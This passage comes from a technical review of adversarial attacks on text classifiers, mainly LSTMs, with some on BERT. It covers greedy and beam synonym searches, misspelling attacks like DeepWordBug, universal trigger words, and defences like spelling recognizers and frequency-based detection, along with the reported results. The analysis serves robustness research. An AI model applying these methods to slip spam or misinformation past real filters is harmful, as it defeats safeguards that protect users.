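Being able to replace the word at one more position helps the attacker at least as much after few replacements as after many. By a classical result on functions with this property, a greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with the same number of replacements.

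Their theorem for recurrent networks concerns a plain network with a single hidden unit. With v_t for the word vector that enters at step t, and ignoring a shift in how the paper numbers the steps, it computes

```
h_t = φ(w h_{t−1} + m · v_t + b)
score = y h_T
```

Here m is a vector of input weights (not the margin), and y is an output weight. If w and y are both positive and the activation function φ is non-decreasing and concave, then f is submodular. A function is concave if its slope never increases, as with tanh for positive inputs. Raising the input of tanh from 0.5 to 1.0 raises its output by 0.30, but raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 adds only 0.14.

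This network does read its score from the last hidden state, but in other respects it is a long way from an LSTM classifier. It has one unit and no gates. The condition on φ is also stricter than it looks, since both tanh and the logistic sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs, and for negative inputs they curve the other way. The theorem covers a network with tanh only while the input to tanh stays positive. (A companion theorem covers a simplified convolutional network, again under restrictive conditions.)

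Gates can make a replacement more damaging after another has been made. In the earlier one-unit LSTM example, adding −0.09 to the memory lowered the margin by 0.26 while the memory was intact, but by 0.32 after the forget gate had erased most of it. If one replacement causes the erasure and another the addition, the addition lowers the margin more after the erasure, so f is not submodular. The violation is small here, and a greedy search would still start with the erasure because it does far more damage by itself. But a greedy search can miss two replacements that are each harmless alone and effective only together, as might happen with a negation and the word it applies to.

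Even where the 63% guarantee applies, the greedy search may not change the prediction. If the best five replacements would lower a margin of 1.5 by 2.0, the search is guaranteed to lower it by at least 1.26, which could leave the margin above zero. The theorem also doesn't cover TextFooler's method, which ranks the words once at the start instead of reconsidering every position after each replacement.

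The practical evidence matters more here than the theorem. Kuleshov and colleagues compared a greedy search that starts with the most important words against a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step and so can recover from a poor first choice. On Yelp reviews, the greedy search reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 10.9%, and the beam search reduced it to 5.9%. (Both are well below the 33.2% accuracy in their main experiment, so the settings must have differed.) The beam search found more adversarial edits, but the greedy search had already found most of them.

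The gap between search methods can be wider when there are fewer acceptable synonyms. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GAversary found many more successful edits than the two simpler attacks. The results cannot prove it, however, because GAversary could also make replacements that the others would reject.

### Why synonyms get different scores

These searches can succeed only because the classifier gives synonyms different contributions. Kuleshov and colleagues propose a statistical explanation. A vocabulary contains thousands of words, many of them rare, and the training set is finite, so some neutral words will occur more often in positive reviews by chance. If "definitely" is one of these and "certainly" is not, replacing one with the other shifts the score without changing what the reviewer means.

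Their model makes it possible to estimate how common this is. Suppose a neutral word has a probability p of occurring in any review, and there are D_0 negative and D_1 positive training reviews. The logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes should be zero, but it varies around zero with a variance of approximately

```
σ² = (1/D_0 + 1/D_1) × (1/p − 1)
```

For a neutral word that occurs in one review in 1,000, with 12,500 reviews in each class, the log ratio of its positive to negative counts has a standard deviation σ of 0.40. About 2.3% of such words will appear at least 2.2 times as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. Among 5,000 such words, about 114 will wrongly look positive, and about as many will wrongly look negative. The variance is larger for rarer words.

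A Naive Bayes classifier adds up one weight per word, and these accidental ratios directly determine the weights. It has no hidden state, yet the same attack reduced its accuracy on Yelp from 88.0% to 44.5%. The proofs simply assume that an LSTM learns the accidental associations too. Pretrained embeddings and regularization should weaken them somewhat. Not all differences between synonyms are accidental. Kuleshov and colleagues mention "awfully", which has a different tone in "an awfully great deal" than in "awfully bad".

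Yelp reviews edited to mislead an LSTM were also tested on other classifiers. The LSTM classified 33.2% of them correctly, compared with 81.1% for Naive Bayes, 85.2% for a word-level convolutional network and 91.0% for a deep character-level one. If all the models had learned the same accidental associations from the same training data, one would expect the edits to mislead the other models more often. The weaknesses seem to depend a good deal on the particular model, and chance correlations in the data can explain only part of them.

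In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) collected the word replacements that most often changed a sentiment classifier's prediction. The most effective replacements for a given word differed between BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. The replacements also worked mainly in one direction. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps to make a positive review look negative, but the reverse replacement doesn't necessarily help to make a negative review look positive. The researchers attribute this partly to how rare some of the words are.

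### Which readout the classifiers used

The papers generally call their target "an LSTM", which might suggest a classifier that reads the last hidden state. Most of them did not:

| Study | Network | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues (2016) | LSTM | Mean pooling |
| Alzantot and colleagues (2018) | LSTM, 128 units | Mean pooling |
| Lei and colleagues (2018) | LSTM, 512 units | Probably mean pooling |
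| Jia and colleagues (2019) | BiLSTM | Mean pooling |
| Ren and colleagues (2019), IMDb | BiLSTM, 64 units in each direction | Probably final states |
| Ren and colleagues (2019), Yahoo! Answers | Two-layer LSTM, 100 units per layer | Probably final state |
| Jin and colleagues (2020) | BiLSTM, 150 units | Max pooling |
| Kuleshov and colleagues (2021) | LSTM, 512 units | Mean pooling |
| Singh and colleagues (2026) | TextAttack's BiLSTM, 75 units in each direction | Max pooling |

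Some of these entries required judgement. Lei and colleagues say only that they follow the architecture in an earlier version of the Kuleshov paper; the published version averages the outputs. Ren and colleagues list a fully connected layer directly after the LSTM and mention no pooling, which suggests that this layer reads the final state. TextAttack's source code shows that the model takes the maximum of each hidden-state entry over all positions before the output layer. The code doesn't mask padding, so a maximum can come from a padding position.

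These attack results cannot show that LSTM classifiers are fragile because they read only the last hidden state. On IMDb, accuracy fell to about 3% for networks with mean pooling and 0.3% for networks with max pooling. The results would be much the same if the weakness came from the embeddings and the way the network adds up evidence, both of which the earlier calculation suggested pooling leaves largely unchanged.

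These results don't rule out that reading only the last hidden state makes a classifier easier to mislead, either. PWWS reduced the accuracy of what was probably a final-state BiLSTM to 2.0% while changing fewer words than TextFooler needed against the max-pooled one, but the two attacks use different synonyms and constraints, so the comparison means very little. A fair test would train the same network with each readout, give every version the same candidate words, and compare how many replacements each withstands. None of the studies in the table did this.

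### Whether the edits keep the label

In most of the attack papers, small groups of readers labeled the edited texts, and they generally chose the original label.

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 edited IMDb reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had people judge film-review sentences edited to mislead the LSTM. The judges' labels matched the original in 92% of cases, and they rated the grammar 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the unedited sentences. In 2025, Enhos and colleagues had five English teachers each label 100 texts edited to mislead BERT rather than an LSTM. The teachers chose the original sentiment for 95.6 of them on average.

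Lei and colleagues had five people label edited and unedited texts and took the majority vote. Accuracy was the same before and after editing for Yelp reviews (100%) and for email (80%), but it fell from 70% to 50% for news articles. Each participant saw 60 texts from the three datasets, half of them edited. If the texts were evenly divided, there were ten per condition, and the drop for news was two articles. Readers were also not very good at recognizing fake news in the unedited articles, so human labels are a weak check for that task.

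The transfer experiment indirectly supports the view that Kuleshov and colleagues' edits to Yelp reviews mostly preserved the sentiment. If the edits had reversed it, the convolutional networks should have been misled almost as often as the LSTM. They still classified 85% and 91% of the edited reviews correctly, so most of these reviews must contain plenty of evidence for the original label.

If these checks are taken at face value, most of the reported vulnerability remains. TextFooler changed the LSTM's prediction for 96% of the film sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly. If readers would keep the original label for 92% of those altered sentences, the attack fools the LSTM without changing the correct label for about 88% of the correctly classified sentences. This figure may be slightly too low, because readers also disagree with the official label of some unedited reviews.

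### Whether the edits keep the meaning

The attacks are also supposed to replace words with synonyms and produce a text whose changes nobody would notice. The evidence that they do this is much worse than the evidence that they leave the text's correct label unchanged.

In two studies, people rated the edited text as only moderately similar to the original. Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers compared edited and original reviews on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Enhos and colleagues' annotators gave an average similarity rating of 3.6 out of 5 and described the edited sentences as "clunky" and "unnatural". TextFooler scored higher for similarity, with 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

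Individual replacements are often plainly wrong. In one of Kuleshov and colleagues' examples, an LSTM changed its output from spam to non-spam after the attack replaced "loan" with "borrower", "accepted" with "recognized" and "refinance" with "subprime". A person would still recognize the message as spam, but these are not synonyms. Singh and colleagues print similar cases from their attacks on BERT and on a convolutional network. BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in a favourable review, removing the praise, and "tears" with "greed" in another. A2T moved an event from Wednesday to Thursday, and several attacks replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities. Such words occur in the same contexts, so methods based on context or word vectors readily propose them. The correct label usually stays the same, but a wrong day or city changes the content of a news article. Singh and colleagues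 collected no human ratings, so nobody knows how many of the successful edits against the LSTM have such faults.

In 2020, Morris and colleagues found that the edits often failed to preserve meaning and that 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. They then asked people how similar two texts have to be for the meaning to count as preserved, and raised TextFooler's thresholds to match. The minimum similarity between the old and new word went from 0.5 to 0.9. With the stricter constraints, the attack success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points, though this was measured on BERT, not an LSTM.

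*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) studied four common ways of generating replacement words, including WordNet and counter-fitted vectors. It found that a large fraction of the proposed words made the sentence ungrammatical or changed its meaning, and that the automatic checks meant to reject such words let many through. This criticism applies equally to attacks on LSTMs, because the replacement words and the checks do not depend on the model under attack.

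Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give the harshest estimate, concluding in *BERT is Robust!* that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They had people rate individual word replacements, then calculated the probability that a whole edited text was acceptable. If half of all replacements are acceptable and an attack makes five, only about 3% of the edited texts contain no bad replacement. But a review with one or two odd words can still be obviously negative, so this estimate can be consistent with readers' 92% agreement on the label.

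### How much of the vulnerability remains

How many of the reported successes against LSTMs are genuine depends on what an edit has to preserve. If it only has to preserve the text's correct label, roughly nine tenths seem to be genuine, based on small studies with a few dozen readers in total. This is the definition that matters to someone trying to get a spam message past a filter, who won't mind clumsy wording. If every replacement has to be a true synonym in a grammatical sentence, most of the successes probably would not count, but the figures for this come from BERT, and an LSTM could be better or worse.

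When Lei and colleagues let an attack replace at most 10% of the words in a Yelp review, with constraints on similarity and fluency, it misled an LSTM on about 5% of the reviews. Letting the attack reword up to 60% of the sentences before replacing words raised this to almost 60%. In one example, the LSTM went from 100% positive to 100% negative on a long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer after the attack reworded one sentence about prices. The new sentence compared the price with "some of the big names below", which is slightly odd but hardly a complaint. Attacks limited to one-for-one synonyms can therefore understate how many harmless edits would mislead a classifier, while attacks with loose constraints overstate it.

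Length also matters, because a 20-word sentence may have only two or three words with good synonyms, and a strict attack soon runs out of options. In a long review, an attacker can discard most of the candidates and still have an enormous number of texts to try. The attack that reduced the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' BiLSTM to 6.9% on IMDb already allowed at most eight closely related substitutes per word and filtered them with a language model. Some of those substitutes will still have been poor, so stricter filtering would raise the accuracy, but it would have to remove a great many of them to bring it close to its original level.

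## Misspellings, rare words and the embedding layer

An attacker can misspell a word instead of finding a synonym for it. Changing one letter of the example review gives "The plot is thin but Okonedo is suberb." A reader will hardly notice, but "suberb" isn't in the vocabulary, so the classifier looks up the unknown token's vector in place of the entire vector for "superb". Almost any other typo in "superb" would produce the same vector, and so would a typo in "dreadful".

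If the unknown token contributes nothing to the running total, a misspelling can only remove evidence, whereas a synonym can add evidence for the wrong class. Removing evidence can still change the prediction. In the invented example with a margin of 1.2, "superb" contributed 0.8 and "funny" 0.6, so misspelling both would reduce the margin to −0.2.

### Misspelling the most important words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built an attack called DeepWordBug on this weakness. It needs only the model's output. It ranks the words of a text by importance and changes a letter in each, starting at the top, until it has made 30 edits. The ranking that worked best on an LSTM compares the output F for the text from word i onwards with the output for the text from the next word onwards:

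```
score(w_i) = F(w_i, w_{i+1}, …, w_T) − F(w_{i+1}, …, w_T)
```

The main target was a word-level BiLSTM with 100 units in each direction, probably without pooling. Gao and colleagues report an average fall in accuracy of 68% for this network and 48% for a character-level convolutional network. These falls are relative. Averaged over the eight datasets, the BiLSTM's accuracy went from 84.6% to 27.1%, a loss of about 58 percentage points, and the convolutional network's went from 83.8% to 44.3%, a loss of about 39 points. Here are the BiLSTM's accuracies on four of the datasets, in per cent:

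| Texts | Average words | Unedited | Random misspellings | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 21.3 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 54 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 28.5 |
| Yelp (two classes) | 130 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 34.5 |
| Enron email (spam or not) | 190 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 25.8 |

Thirty edits is a lot for a 41-word article. In one published example, a short work email, most of the words are misspelled. Gao and colleagues believe that most readers would still understand such texts, but they did not test this. The random control's result is also odd, because misspelling 30 of the 41 words in a typical news article would probably lower accuracy by much more than 1.2 points. Perhaps many of the randomly chosen positions were padding.

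DeepWordBug's typos, made to mislead one LSTM, also misled others, including some with different embeddings, and reduced their accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. Kuleshov and colleagues' synonym edits transferred much less well. A likely reason is that a synonym edit depends on one model's particular associations, while a typo removes a word that every model relies on. But DeepWordBug also changed more words, which may explain some of the difference, and the transfer tests involved only LSTMs.

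### Whether the unknown token itself does the damage

Gao and colleagues trained four LSTMs with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words, and the attack worked about equally well on all of them. This is unsurprising in one respect, because a typo is missing from both large and small vocabularies, while the words that determine a topic or sentiment are usually common enough to be in both.

The result weakens the case that a badly trained unknown vector causes the errors. With a smaller vocabulary, the unknown token appears more often in training, so the network has more chance to learn to ignore it. The 5,000-word network should therefore have been more robust, but it wasn't. This suggests that losing the original word matters more than what replaces it. However, the range of vocabulary sizes was narrow, and all four networks may have had enough examples of the unknown token to learn a reasonable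 vector for it.

Gao and colleagues retrained an LSTM for ten epochs on 20,000 edited texts together with the originals. Accuracy on edited texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly. The retrained network still receives the unknown token for a misspelled word, so it cannot have recovered the words. It must have made better use of the rest of the text, so missing information was not the only cause of the earlier errors.

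A less flattering explanation is that the network may have learned that when a text has many unknown tokens, the remaining words suggest the wrong label, because the attack deletes the words that support the correct one. Gao and colleagues don't report a new search for edits against the retrained network, which might have found more errors.

In some datasets, the unknown token is evidence for a class. In the Enron set, 70% of its occurrences are in spam. If the two classes had the same number of words, a Naive Bayes classifier would add log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the spam score for every typo. This probably explains why even random misspellings lowered the BiLSTM's performance on Enron by almost 29 points. Typos are therefore better at getting an ordinary email blocked than at getting spam through.

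### Correcting the spelling first

An obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. Gao and colleagues tried this with an off-the-shelf autocorrector after the attack had reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 88% to between 12% and 15%. Accuracy recovered to between 62% and 82% when each misspelled word had one wrong letter or one swap, but only to 34% when the attack deleted two letters from each word.

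*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) studied much smaller edits. The attacker could make one or two edits per sentence. Each edit swapped two letters, or dropped, added or mistyped one, inside a word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last letters unchanged. When limited to one edit, the attacker tried every possible one. Readers judged that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones. These edits therefore fit the definition of an adversarial edit better than many synonym replacements do.

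Their BiLSTMs classified film-review sentences as positive or negative from the first and last states. The recognizer columns show the most robust version of the defence, and all figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Input to the BiLSTM | No attack | One edit | Two edits | One edit, with recognizer | Two edits, with recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
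| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 | 61.5 | 55.5 |

The recognizer is a separate BiLSTM that predicts the intended word at each position. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore produce the same input, and such swaps did essentially no harm to the word-level classifier when the recognizer was in place. The recognizer has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and its most robust version replaces any word it cannot identify with the neutral word "a".

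Another version consults a second recognizer, with a vocabulary of more than 78,000 words, in such cases. It gets fewer words wrong (6.9% instead of 10.6%) but protects the word-level classifier less well, with 59.6% accuracy after one edit. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

```
sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs reaching the classifier) / (edits tried)
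```

A recognizer that maps many different typos to the same output leaves the attacker with few options, even if that output is wrong. For word-level classifiers, sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word and 13.1% with the second recognizer.

The defence raised the word-level BiLSTM's accuracy by less than five points against one edit and by about 14 against two. A recognizer that gets one word in ten wrong may be good enough for accidental typos, but an attacker needs it to get only one important word wrong. With an ordinary spell checker, After the Deadline, the BiLSTM's accuracy after one edit was 55.8%, slightly lower than with no defence.

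### Characters and subwords as input

Pruthi and colleagues found that one edit reduced the accuracy of a character-level BiLSTM more than that of a word-level one, even though a character-level model doesn't need an unknown token for misspelled words. The character-level model kept 46% of its original accuracy and the word-level model kept 74%. There are about 200 ways to add one letter inside "beautiful". A word-level model treats nearly all of them as the same unknown token, which gives an attacker little to choose from, while a character-level model receives a different input for each, so the attacker can pick the most damaging one.

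*KOMBO* (2026) tested models on Korean sentence pairs with random typos at rates of up to 40%. The performance of models that read characters or parts of characters declined gradually, while models that read larger units were highly vulnerable. *TokSuite* (2025) similarly found that typos tend to harm language models more when their tokenizers keep whole words as single tokens. Small units therefore seem to help against accidental typos but to give a deliberate attacker more options.

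Subword tokenizers, which most current language models use, split rare words into pieces from a fixed list. A typo can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, so an LSTM would receive different vectors and take more steps. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that character edits changed the token sequence 6.2 to 9.8 times as much as word edits across five tokenizers. Part of that difference could come from how the edits are counted. If the same noise rate applies to characters in one case and words in the other, editing 10% of the characters affects far more than 10% of the words. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that most word edits leave a sentence's embedding close to those of clean sentences, while many character edits move it well away.

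Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, give results for attacks on a BiLSTM from BODEGA, a framework for testing misinformation classifiers. According to *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), this network splits text into subwords with BERT's tokenizer and classifies from the joined final states of its two directions, without pooling. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, succeeded on 24% to 58% of the texts, depending on the task, so subword input doesn't make an LSTM immune to typos. Without a word-level version of the same network to compare, we can't tell whether subwords helped. BeamAttack, which replaces or removes whole words, succeeded on 97% to 100%, but human judges who checked a sample of its edits, nearly all made against another model, found that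 only 7% preserved the meaning.

### Rare synonyms

The embedding layer may also contribute to the success of synonym attacks. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the training texts. In attacks on a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, the substitutes were consistently rarer. For the LSTM, the average log frequencies correspond to these typical counts:

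| Texts | Attack | Replaced word | Substitute | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random synonyms | 2,000 | 33 | 64.7 |
| IMDb | Most harmful synonyms, random positions | 2,000 | 16 | 3.2 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 490 | 22 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 600 | 33 | 1.6 |
| SST | Random synonyms | 220 | 7 | 73.4 |
| SST | Most harmful synonyms, random positions | 220 | 10 | 48.5 |
| SST | Genetic | 74 | 7 | 21.3 |
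| SST | PWWS | 120 | 15 | 28.6 |

The gap in frequency between the original words and their replacements is wider for random synonyms, which aren't selected to mislead the classifier, than for the genetic attack or PWWS. The synonym lists alone can therefore produce this gap, because most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself. Rarity alone also does much less damage than a search for harmful synonyms. Random synonyms reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 83.1% to 64.7% on IMDb and from 85.2% to 73.4% on SST.

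The first two rows give some support to the idea that poorly trained embeddings also matter. Both attacks choose positions at random and use the same lists, but choosing the most harmful synonym halves the substitutes' typical count in the training texts, from 33 to 16. Excluding substitutes that never occur in those texts, the count falls from about 81 to 25. So on IMDb, the synonyms that mislead this LSTM most tend to be the rarer ones. The evidence from SST is weaker, because the count falls only when absent words are excluded, from about 45 to 30.

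A rare word's vector gets few updates in training, so it may not fit the rest of the network as well as a common word's vector. The accidental associations with a class that Kuleshov and colleagues describe are also strongest for rare words, so when a rare word misleads the classifier, its frequency alone cannot show which of the two is responsible.

Some synonyms are missing from the model's vocabulary, and substituting one of them works exactly like a misspelling. If Mozes and colleagues gave missing words a log frequency of zero, their averages imply that about a third of the genetic attack's substitutes on SST were missing, compared with about 6% on IMDb.

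Mozes and colleagues used the frequency gap to detect attacks. Their method replaces each rare word with a more frequent word of similar meaning and flags the text if the probability of the predicted class drops by more than a set threshold. They chose the threshold so that the method would flag at most 10% of unedited validation texts. For comparison, a simpler method replaces only the words missing from the vocabulary. These are the results for the LSTM in per cent, where F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct:

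| Texts and attack | Accuracy after attack | Unknown words replaced | Rare words replaced | F1, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, genetic | 1.2 | 10.9 | 54.9 | 78.0 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 1.6 | 17.3 | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| SST, genetic | 21.3 | 37.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| SST, PWWS | 28.6 | 49.7 | 67.2 | 63.4 |

On IMDb, most of the damage came from rare words that were in the network's vocabulary. This doesn't prove that their rarity caused it. The original word is usually more common than its replacement, so a method that substitutes common synonyms will often restore the original, whatever made the replacement harmful.

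Mozes and colleagues also tried limiting the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original word. The attacks became much less effective, but the limit also left fewer candidates. A better test would give the attacker equal numbers of rare and common candidates.

### Word sequences that mislead on many texts

Some short word sequences change a classifier's prediction on a large share of all texts. In 2019, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, searched for them with gradients. They start with random words, move each word's embedding in the direction that raises the loss, replace the result with the nearest real word, and repeat this over many texts. They inserted the sequences at the start of AG News articles and tested three kinds of LSTM classifier:

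| Readout | No added words | One word | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | 93.4 | 49.7 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 92.8 | 87.9 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| BiLSTM, last states | 93.2 | 89.1 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

Inserting one word made the last-state LSTM lose almost half its accuracy, while the other two models lost only about five points. With three words, all three models were close to 25%, which is chance level for four topics. Pooling therefore seems to protect against one inserted word but not against three. Five random words reduced accuracy by only about 5%, so the effect depends on which words are inserted. The sequences found for the last-state LSTM consist mostly of rare technical terms, which push articles towards the science and technology class.

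Surprisingly, the last-state LSTM was least accurate with the added word at the start (49.7%), compared with 92.0% with it in the middle and 88.7% with it at the end. With forget gates of 0.9, the direct path would carry only about 1.5% of a change across 40 words, so this network clearly retains early words much better than that. A word at the start can also affect how the LSTM processes every later word. Alternatively, the search may simply have found a more misleading word for the start.

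In 2021, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, examined whether pretrained embeddings contribute to the problem. They compared a last-state LSTM with a self-attention network, which computes each word's vector from all the words in the text. The pretrained vectors came from GloVe and FastText, which give each word one fixed vector, or from BERT, whose vectors depend on context. Training did not change these vectors. The attacks added three words, excluding sentiment words, and tried to move texts into one chosen class. These are the highest success rates among three attack methods, in per cent:

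| Texts | Network | No pretraining | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | LSTM | 53 | 44 | 85 | 43 |
| SST | Self-attention | 43 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 100 | 89 | 58 | 16 |
| Yelp | Self-attention | 15 | 97 | 98 | 10 |
| AG News | LSTM | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| AG News | Self-attention | 2 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are more vulnerable than self-attention networks and that pretrained embeddings can make networks more vulnerable. The first conclusion holds for the networks without pretraining, but with GloVe or FastText vectors, the self-attention network was easier to mislead on both sets of reviews. The second conclusion fits the self-attention network well but not the LSTM, for which FastText raised the attack success rate on SST and lowered it on Yelp.

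On Yelp, sequences found on an LSTM with FastText vectors worked much better on other networks with FastText vectors than on networks with GloVe vectors, which suggests that the shared embeddings matter. On SST, such sequences worked well on both kinds of network, so shared embeddings can't be the whole explanation there.

Another possible cause is the training data, which all the networks for a given task share. Li and colleagues measured how closely a word w is associated with a class y:

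```
PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]
```

This is zero if the word occurs in the class as often as expected by chance, and positive if it occurs more often. The sequences found for LSTMs and convolutional networks contained many words that occur almost only in the target class. One such word occurred 11 times in the SST training data, always in that class. But when Li and colleagues inserted the five words most closely associated with the target class, one at a time, each misled the LSTM on only 10% or 20% of the texts. The association explains part of the effect, but the search evidently finds combinations that work much better.

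Li and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues, in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2021), concluded the opposite, that the architecture matters more for transfer than the pretrained embeddings do. Yuan and colleagues made a separate edit for each text, so both results may be right for their own kind of attack.

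## Whether recurrent models are easier to mislead than other architectures

Synonym attacks also mislead classifiers without recurrence, including Naive Bayes, convolutional networks and BERT. Recurrence could still make a classifier easier to mislead, because a changed word affects every later state. A transformer has no such chain of states, because attention connects every word directly to every other. Several studies have compared LSTMs with transformers, but the networks usually differ in other ways besides recurrence.

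### Changing one word in a Yelp review

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, trained three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews: a BiLSTM with attention pooling, BERT, and a small BERT with three layers and no pre-training. Pre-training gives BERT a knowledge of language that the BiLSTM lacks, and this could be why BERT withstands attacks, if it does. If the small BERT withstands them too, the architecture is a more likely reason. Test accuracy was 90.7% for the BiLSTM, 93.7% for BERT and 87.3% for the small BERT.

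The attacks could replace one word in each of 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Small BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Listed synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Word with the lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Word with the highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 |
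| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 50 | 53 |

The greedy attacks find the most important word by replacing each word in turn with a vector of zeros, then try replacing that word with others from the vocabulary. The constrained version looks for a replacement that changes the sentence's embedding as little as possible.

The constrained attack misled the BiLSTM 28 points more often than BERT and 25 points more often than the small BERT, so pre-training explains little of the gap between the BiLSTM and BERT. Pre-training seems to matter more with listed synonyms, where the small BERT's rate is about halfway between the other two, but the 12-point difference between the BiLSTM and the small BERT is only about twice its standard error.

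The small BERT was easier to mislead than the BiLSTM when the attack replaced the word with the lowest attention. But the attention attacks aren't directly comparable across the models. The BiLSTM's attention weights determine how much each state contributes to the output, while the weights used for the two BERT models came from the first layer, with more layers between it and the output.

Hsieh and colleagues also found the recurrent model easier to mislead in two other tasks, though with weaker controls. When the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, the constrained attack succeeded 95% of the time against the BiLSTM and 75% against BERT. The small BERT could not learn this task well enough to be included. In machine translation, one typo per sentence lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 46% for an LSTM and 25% for a transformer.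 The transformer was a ready-made public model, so its training may have differed as well as its architecture.

### How readers judged the edits

The constrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary, not just synonyms. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", it made the BiLSTM's prediction negative by replacing "my" with "cello". The word "enjoyed" was still there, but its attention weight fell from 0.53 to 0.31. To mislead BERT, the attack replaced "enjoyed", the only word of praise, with "jammed".

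Across all the edited texts, though, the edits for the BiLSTM were worse than those for BERT. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk raters judged each text. They gave the original label in 52.1% of judgements for texts edited to mislead the BiLSTM, where guessing would give 50%, and in 68.8% for texts edited to mislead BERT. They also found the BERT texts more readable.

Many of the attack's successes are therefore not adversarial edits. If the raters' shares apply to the successful edits, about 41 of the 100 reviews have an edit that misleads the BiLSTM without changing the review's true label, compared with 34 for BERT. Chance could easily produce a gap of seven reviews in a sample of 100. The same correction is not possible for the small BERT, the model that controls for pre-training, because the raters did not judge its texts.

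The constraint also seems to have differed between the models. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that distances between BERT's embeddings reflect meaning better, which implies that the attack used the embeddings of whichever model it was attacking. If so, the edits allowed against the BiLSTM differed from those allowed against BERT. BERT may look more robust partly because its embeddings ruled out more nonsensical replacements, or it may look less robust than it is because the attack had better words to choose from.

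### A theorem about attention scores

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why attention should limit the effect of a changed word. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of words i and j, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to build a new vector for each word:

```
s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j
α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)
z_i  = Σ_j α_ij W_V x_j
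```

Suppose an edit adds δ to the vector of word p. For every other word i, only one score changes, and it changes by x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ δ. The theorem assumes that the word vectors are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Then the expected size of the change is at most

```
E |Δs_ip| ≤ C ‖δ‖ / √d,    where C = ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖
```

To see why, let u = W_Q W_Kᵀ δ, a fixed vector of length at most C‖δ‖. A random unit vector has no preferred direction, so its squared component along any fixed direction averages 1/d. So x_i · u has mean square ‖u‖²/d and mean absolute value at most ‖u‖/√d.

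With 100 dimensions, C = 1 and an edit of length 1, the average change in a score is at most 0.1. By Markov's inequality, at most a fifth of the scores are expected to change by 0.5 or more, so such an edit can change a few scores a lot, but not all of them.

Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a simple recurrent network, z_i = σ(A x_i + B z_{i−1}), in which changing one word alters every later state. They conclude that an attacker can influence a recurrent network's states more easily. This does not follow, because the changes to later states can be small. In the sentiment LSTMs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed, most disturbances faded within a few words, and only those along the line of fixed points lasted to the end.

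Attention also changes every word's vector. Even if no score changed, z_i would change by α_ip W_V δ, because the new word contributes different content. With equal weights in a 100-word text, each vector changes by a hundredth of W_V δ. The bound applies only to the scores, not to this change in content.

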